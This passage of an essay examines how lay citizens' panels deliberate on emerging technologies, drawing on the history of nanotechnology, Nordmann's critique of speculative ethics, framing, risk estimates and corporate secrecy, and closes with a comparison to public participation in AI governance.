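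The idea of nanorobots also outlasted the plans to build them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Reuters had to tell readers that the vaccines contained no nanorobotic technology.

Scientific American's *A Big Bet on Nanotechnology Has Paid Off* argued in 2021 that the American programme had delivered more than it promised. That is a fair claim about usefulness, but the programme delivered different things from those the public had heard about. A panel that discussed molecular assemblers in 2000 would have produced little advice that applied to a vaccine based on nanotechnology. It might have done better with questions that apply to any technology, such as who may refuse it, who checks it and who owns it.

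### Nordmann's objection to speculative ethics

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks that debating imaginary devices wastes time and does harm. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) describes arguments that begin with something that might happen and end as though it will. For example, if doctors could ever stop people ageing, society would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a form of murder. The question is reasonable as a hypothetical, but Nordmann finds that it turns into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however remote the treatment may be.

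Nordmann's criticism extended to people who favoured public debate. James Wilsdon, who advocated upstream engagement, had written of enhancement technologies moving out of science fiction into the laboratory "and eventually into the marketplace". Nordmann replied that the first practical step should have been to find out exactly what new capabilities people were likely to face.

He makes three complaints about such arguments. The first is that they mislead people about what is likely. The second is that they use up scarce ethical attention on incredible futures while real developments, such as deep brain stimulation, go unexamined. In deep brain stimulation, electrodes relieve tremors or severe depression at the flick of a switch, and they can also change a patient's mood. The third is that people can't intelligibly imagine an enhanced human being, because they have only their present wants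 to judge by. This last complaint seems the weakest. It may be true of a wholly new kind of person, but most people can say quite clearly what they would do with a better memory.

Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, observed that ethicists worried about machines that read thoughts, although linguists, psychologists and brain scientists were nowhere near explaining what such a machine would have to read. Meanwhile, few discussed remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

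Critics reply that the attention a possibility deserves depends on how bad it would be as well as how likely it is. The editors of a book on nanoethics wrote that even if advanced nanotechnology was a remote possibility, its scenarios were "so disruptive that they merit consideration". *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, which deals mainly with computing, adds that speculation can bring out values and questions that nobody would otherwise raise. Sarewitz and Karas (2007) make a more political case in *Policy Implications of Technologies for Cognitive Enhancement*. They accept that most of the technologies they discuss are speculative, but prefer early discussion to the usual response after the event, which brings divisive politics and unsatisfactory rules.

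The nanomedicine workshops support Nordmann and Rip's critics. Nordmann and Rip count theranostic devices among the distractions of speculative ethics, but the British participants' mistrust of these devices was the workshops' most informative result, perhaps because the participants were speculating about something the funder might soon pay for.

Some predictions of progress have also turned out better than Nordmann expected. He mocked the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and the minutes projected that it would reach natural speech by about 2020. In 2023 two Californian teams reported implants that let patients produce 62 and 78 words a minute, up to half the speed of ordinary conversation, so the forecast was too early but not absurd. Nordmann was still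 right that such devices are a long way from reading private thoughts, since they pick up a patient's attempts to speak.

Another of Nordmann's examples has held up less well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that people should consider the possibility of human-level artificial intelligence by 2050 because nobody could rule it out. Nordmann likened this reasoning to creationists' demands for equal treatment, and called the prospect incredible. Now that AI systems are proving theorems, Bostrom's advice looks sound, but his reasoning was still weak because it would have justified preparing for assemblers just as strongly.

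Armin Grunwald, another German philosopher, takes a middle position. He thinks speculation can help people reflect on future technologies, provided they are clear about what kind of knowledge it rests on, but that it should not count as applied ethics. An organiser could apply this by dividing the briefing into technologies already in use, those now being funded, and those that need a breakthrough first. Nordmann suggests checking whether a vision underlies research that is already funded, which is much easier than checking whether the vision will come true. He also does not object to people using wild scenarios to explore what they value.

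Problems of this sort usually show up in the wording of the briefing. If a paragraph starts with "could" and finishes with "will", the writer should have to justify the change.

### When the organisers supply the opinions

Around the time of the American nanotechnology panels, 81% of Americans thought they were not well informed about the subject, according to Scheufele, and scores on true-or-false questions had barely risen since 2004. Over half the panellists in 2008 began with no opinion on the balance of benefits and risks, and had to form one mostly from what the organisers gave them. Nordmann and Rip write that social scientists sometimes confront the public with dramatic visions to get interesting responses. In such cases, the organisers may be recording reactions to the visions they presented.

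People can hold a real opinion about a technology even if they formed it only recently. Jurors, for example, form their opinions of a case during the trial, and courts prefer that they know nothing about it beforehand. People also draw on convictions they already hold when they judge a device they had never heard of. In May 2006 Sarewitz and Karas held a workshop in Arizona on drugs, implants and other technologies that might improve human thinking, and distinguished four outlooks. The questions in the table illustrate what each outlook might lead someone to ask.

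| Outlook | Main belief | Question about a memory implant |
|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire | Individuals should decide for themselves | May an adult simply buy one? |
| Managed technological optimism | The benefits are great but need active government | Who will test it, and who will help people afford it? |
| Managed technological scepticism | Quality of life depends more on institutions than on technologies | Would better schools do more good? |
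| Human essentialism | There is a human essence that nobody should modify | Should anyone make it at all? |

A briefing that covers only safety and price gives people with the first two outlooks plenty to discuss and the others almost nothing. The panel may then appear to accept the implant and ask only for good regulation. Sarewitz and Karas found that people of all four outlooks valued openness and reliable information but wanted to talk about different things. An organiser can therefore check that a draft briefing includes at least one serious argument that people of each outlook would recognise as their own.

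Organisers can also measure how much a briefing influences people, but the panel itself is too small for this. If they split 15 members into groups of seven and eight and gave each group a different version, even a gap of 50 percentage points could be due to chance. With two random groups of 200 survey respondents, a gap of a little over 10 points would show that the wording mattered. It would be sensible to run the survey before the panel meets, so that organisers can still rewrite the text.

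During the event, the facilitator should listen for members who repeat the briefing's phrases but can't say what would change their minds. Asking everyone the main questions again six months later would show which opinions lasted. The report can also record people's conditions for accepting a technology, and let them say they're undecided. A condition such as "only if I can switch it off myself" is useful to a designer even if the person later changes sides.

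### Firms and governments out of reach

If a national panel recommends stopping work on enhancement implants and the government agrees, a company can still move its laboratory abroad, where another government may welcome it. In 2011, Scheufele thought competition with Europe, India and China for patents was one reason the stakes of science policy had risen. Foreign companies received 51% of the patents that the United States granted in 2009.

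Governments often describe research programmes as part of such a race. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026), which explains a request for $1.45 billion, lists keeping the United States a world leader as the first goal. Public engagement is part of the fourth goal, along with expanding the workforce. A panel that wanted to slow the research would be asking officials to act against the programme's first goal.

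Smaller countries feel the pressure as well. In *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?*, Harper recalls running a nanotechnology consultancy and organising business conferences for years. In 2005 and 2006, events in Singapore and India introduced governments and investors to companies, while officials in Riyadh planned a national nanotechnology centre. Harper remembers people around the world searching because they could tell that something was happening and didn't want to miss it.

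Even so, a government controls its own research money and the conditions for selling products on its territory. The French duty to declare nanomaterials covers imports, so a company can't avoid it by moving its factory abroad. The argument that somebody else will do the work also holds only if others are able to do it. In 1974 so few laboratories could join pieces of DNA that a letter from eleven scientists was enough to bring about a pause. This is another reason to hold a debate at the exploratory stage, since later there will be more people to persuade.

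How much a national decision can achieve depends largely on where the harm would occur. If a skin cream contains a harmful particle, import rules protect would-be users. If the danger is an organism that spreads, as with mirror life, strict rules in one country are little help when a neighbour has none. Enhancement falls in between. A country could keep memory implants out of its clinics, but citizens competing for jobs with people who had implants might still feel pressure to get them.

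An organiser can often anticipate this problem if the sponsor says in the opening speech that rivals will go ahead regardless. Recommendations that begin "the world should" are another sign. The facilitator can ask members to sort their drafts by who could carry them out: the sponsor alone, the national parliament, or several governments together. If a recommendation needs several governments, the panel needs to say how they could act on it, for example through technical standards. Harper counts 118 published international standards on nanotechnology and 36 in preparation, all from a committee set up in 2005. National standards bodies send the delegates to such committees, so a panel can address its advice to its own country's body.

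Panels in several countries can also discuss the same question at once. In September 2009, before the Copenhagen climate summit, the Danish Board of Technology coordinated meetings of about 4,000 people in 38 countries on a single day. The negotiators had no duty to consider the results. For a new technology, panels might be more effective if held only in the three or four countries that have most of the laboratories, provided each government has agreed to reply.

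### Small chances of disaster

Carbon nanotubes are sheets of carbon atoms rolled into tiny tubes. Jones points out that a harmless flat mineral also has a rolled-up relative, which is a form of asbestos. But milk is full of nanoscale particles, and people drink it safely. A layperson who hears both comparisons can't tell which one applies, and would be unwise to choose the more vivid one.

The difficulty is worse for rare catastrophes, where experts have no cases to count. Jones judged in 2004 that engineers could not make an artificial rival to natural life for at least 20 years. He thought that whether they ever could depended on how close evolution had come to the best design, and nobody knew how many alternatives had started and failed. He would be "very surprised" if people could do better than evolution. His opinion was informed, but it didn't rest on a calculation that anybody could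 check.

Sarewitz and Karas conclude from such uncertainty that scientists and non-scientists are both ignorant of the future, and that an expert's speculative enthusiasm is no more rational than a layperson's speculative fear. They suggest paying a "red team" of specialists to imagine what could go wrong, since most experts on a technology have an interest in its progress. The red team is a good idea, but the argument for it goes too far, because experts and laypeople are equally ignorant only about some things. Neither can say how implants would change family life, but a physicist knows much more than a layperson about whether a tiny submarine would stick to the wall.

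The panel should therefore leave the probabilities to specialists and consider what to do about them. Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of a disaster from a research programme at 1 in 10,000 a year, and another puts it at 1 in a million. Over 30 years, the chance is about 1 in 330 on the first estimate and 1 in 33,000 on the second. Members can't decide who is right, but they can say whether they would accept the programme on each estimate. If they would accept it even at the higher risk, or refuse it even at the lower one, the experts' disagreement doesn't affect their answer.

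If they would accept it only at the lower risk, they have to decide who must prove what before the work continues. Nordmann accuses Bostrom and a colleague of unfairly shifting the burden of proof by expecting people who reject enhancement to show that they aren't just attached to the way things are. But where the burden should lie depends on the harm each mistake would do. Delaying a safe treatment harms the patients waiting for it, while allowing a dangerous experiment may harm everyone, perhaps permanently. People can weigh those harms without training in biology, and the Cambridge board did something similar when it borrowed the standard of proof from criminal trials.

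Trust in institutions can matter more than the official risk figure. Suppose a safety agency reports a risk of 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its analysis contains a serious mistake, in which case the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million (0.99 × 1 in a million, plus 0.01 × 1 in 1,000), and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Laypeople can reasonably ask whether the agency publishes its errors, who funds it, and whether it has ever stopped anything.

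A panel probably does not understand the evidence well enough to judge it if its members are arguing about which witness seemed more honest, or if its draft contains a probability that no expert gave. The organiser can then ask the opposing experts to write a joint page on where they disagree and what evidence would settle it. The panel can set the highest risk it would tolerate and leave a technical body to report publicly on whether the work stays below it. Very small numbers will still be hard to grasp, even for experts, so it helps to ask the same question both as a percentage and as a number of disasters in 10,000 similar programmes.

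### Secrecy and speed

Danish researchers and consumer and environmental groups keep a public database of products sold as containing nanomaterials. National Law Review's *Nanodatabase adds product number 4000* reports that 1,617 of the products held the material suspended in a liquid. In about 75% of those, the compilers did not know what the material was. A lay panel on the safety of such liquids, and the toxicologists advising it, could not have learned which nanomaterial most of them contained.

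Companies can also bring products to market faster than organisers can consult the public. A participatory assessment may take a year, and by 2011 Americans could buy over 1,000 products made with nanotechnology. Scheufele quotes the ethicist George Khushf, who warned in 2006 that new ethical issues were arising faster than anyone could think them through.

The word "nanotechnology" then began to disappear. Time magazine reports that a nanotechnology investment fund closed in 2014, after doing worse than the stock market in seven of the previous eight years. Many companies that had put "nano" in their names now called themselves materials, semiconductor or drug companies. The change was mostly in how they described themselves, so anyone organising a debate on "nanotechnology" might no longer have thought to invite them.

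The history also suggests that there may be time for public input. Jones thought that scientists nearly always overestimate what they can do in ten years and underestimate what they can do in 50. In Harper's account, the slow part came after the first successful demonstration, when companies had to make a material consistently, measure it, agree standards and persuade customers to test it. Harper co-founded a firm that sought £350,000 to sell instruments for seeing nanoparticles in liquid. Without such instruments, nobody could prove that a product was consistent or monitor workers' exposure to it. A panel could inform decisions at each of these steps.

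A technology's long exploratory stage can end suddenly. A scientific review in 2016 already placed lipid nanoparticles among the most common carriers for RNA. When the pandemic came, companies had vaccines on the market within a year, and no organiser could have set up and finished a useful debate in that time. One solution is to recruit a standing panel in advance and call it together at a few weeks' notice. Members who serve for years may grow close to the experts they meet, so the organiser should replace some of them every year.

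Secrecy is harder to handle because companies have legitimate reasons to protect a recipe, but a panel seldom needs the recipe. An independent toxicologist could read the file in confidence and tell members what the material is, how people would come into contact with it and which tests the company has not done. Public funders can require this disclosure as a condition of a grant, and they have the most influence before they pay. If a company refuses, the panel can state what information it lacked and decide whether to recommend anything without it.

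Defining the subject by use instead of by label also helps. A debate about sprays that people might breathe in would still cover a spray maker that had dropped "nano" from its name. Organisers can check trade conference programmes to see what firms are offering one another, often well before the products reach the shops.

### The comparison with AI

In 2026 the historian Luis Campos published an essay in *Science* about the Cambridge hearings, where a protest sign read "No recombination without representation!" In Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, Campos says readers may have AI in mind, and that the ways people weigh the prospects and risks of new technologies "are often familiar".

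Others want new institutions. The Citizens' Track on AI, whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, campaigns to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. In September 2026 it held workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies. Introducing an interview with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that demand for AI regulation has surged, but that polls give only a broad indication of how people would judge particular proposals.

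Even people who favour participation have reasons to doubt how far it can reach. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, observes that recent citizens' assemblies have been mainly European and mostly about climate. He adds that senior American decision-makers showed little interest in such proposals under either Trump or Biden, and that evaluation is still at an early stage. According to *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, AI investment is mostly private and at least ten times the public spending on nanotechnology, so advising a public funder would affect less of the work.

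AI is also already in mass use, so no assembly can debate it before commercialisation. Assemblies can still consider later decisions, such as which systems a public service should buy, what developers must disclose, and what evidence they should provide before releasing a more capable model.
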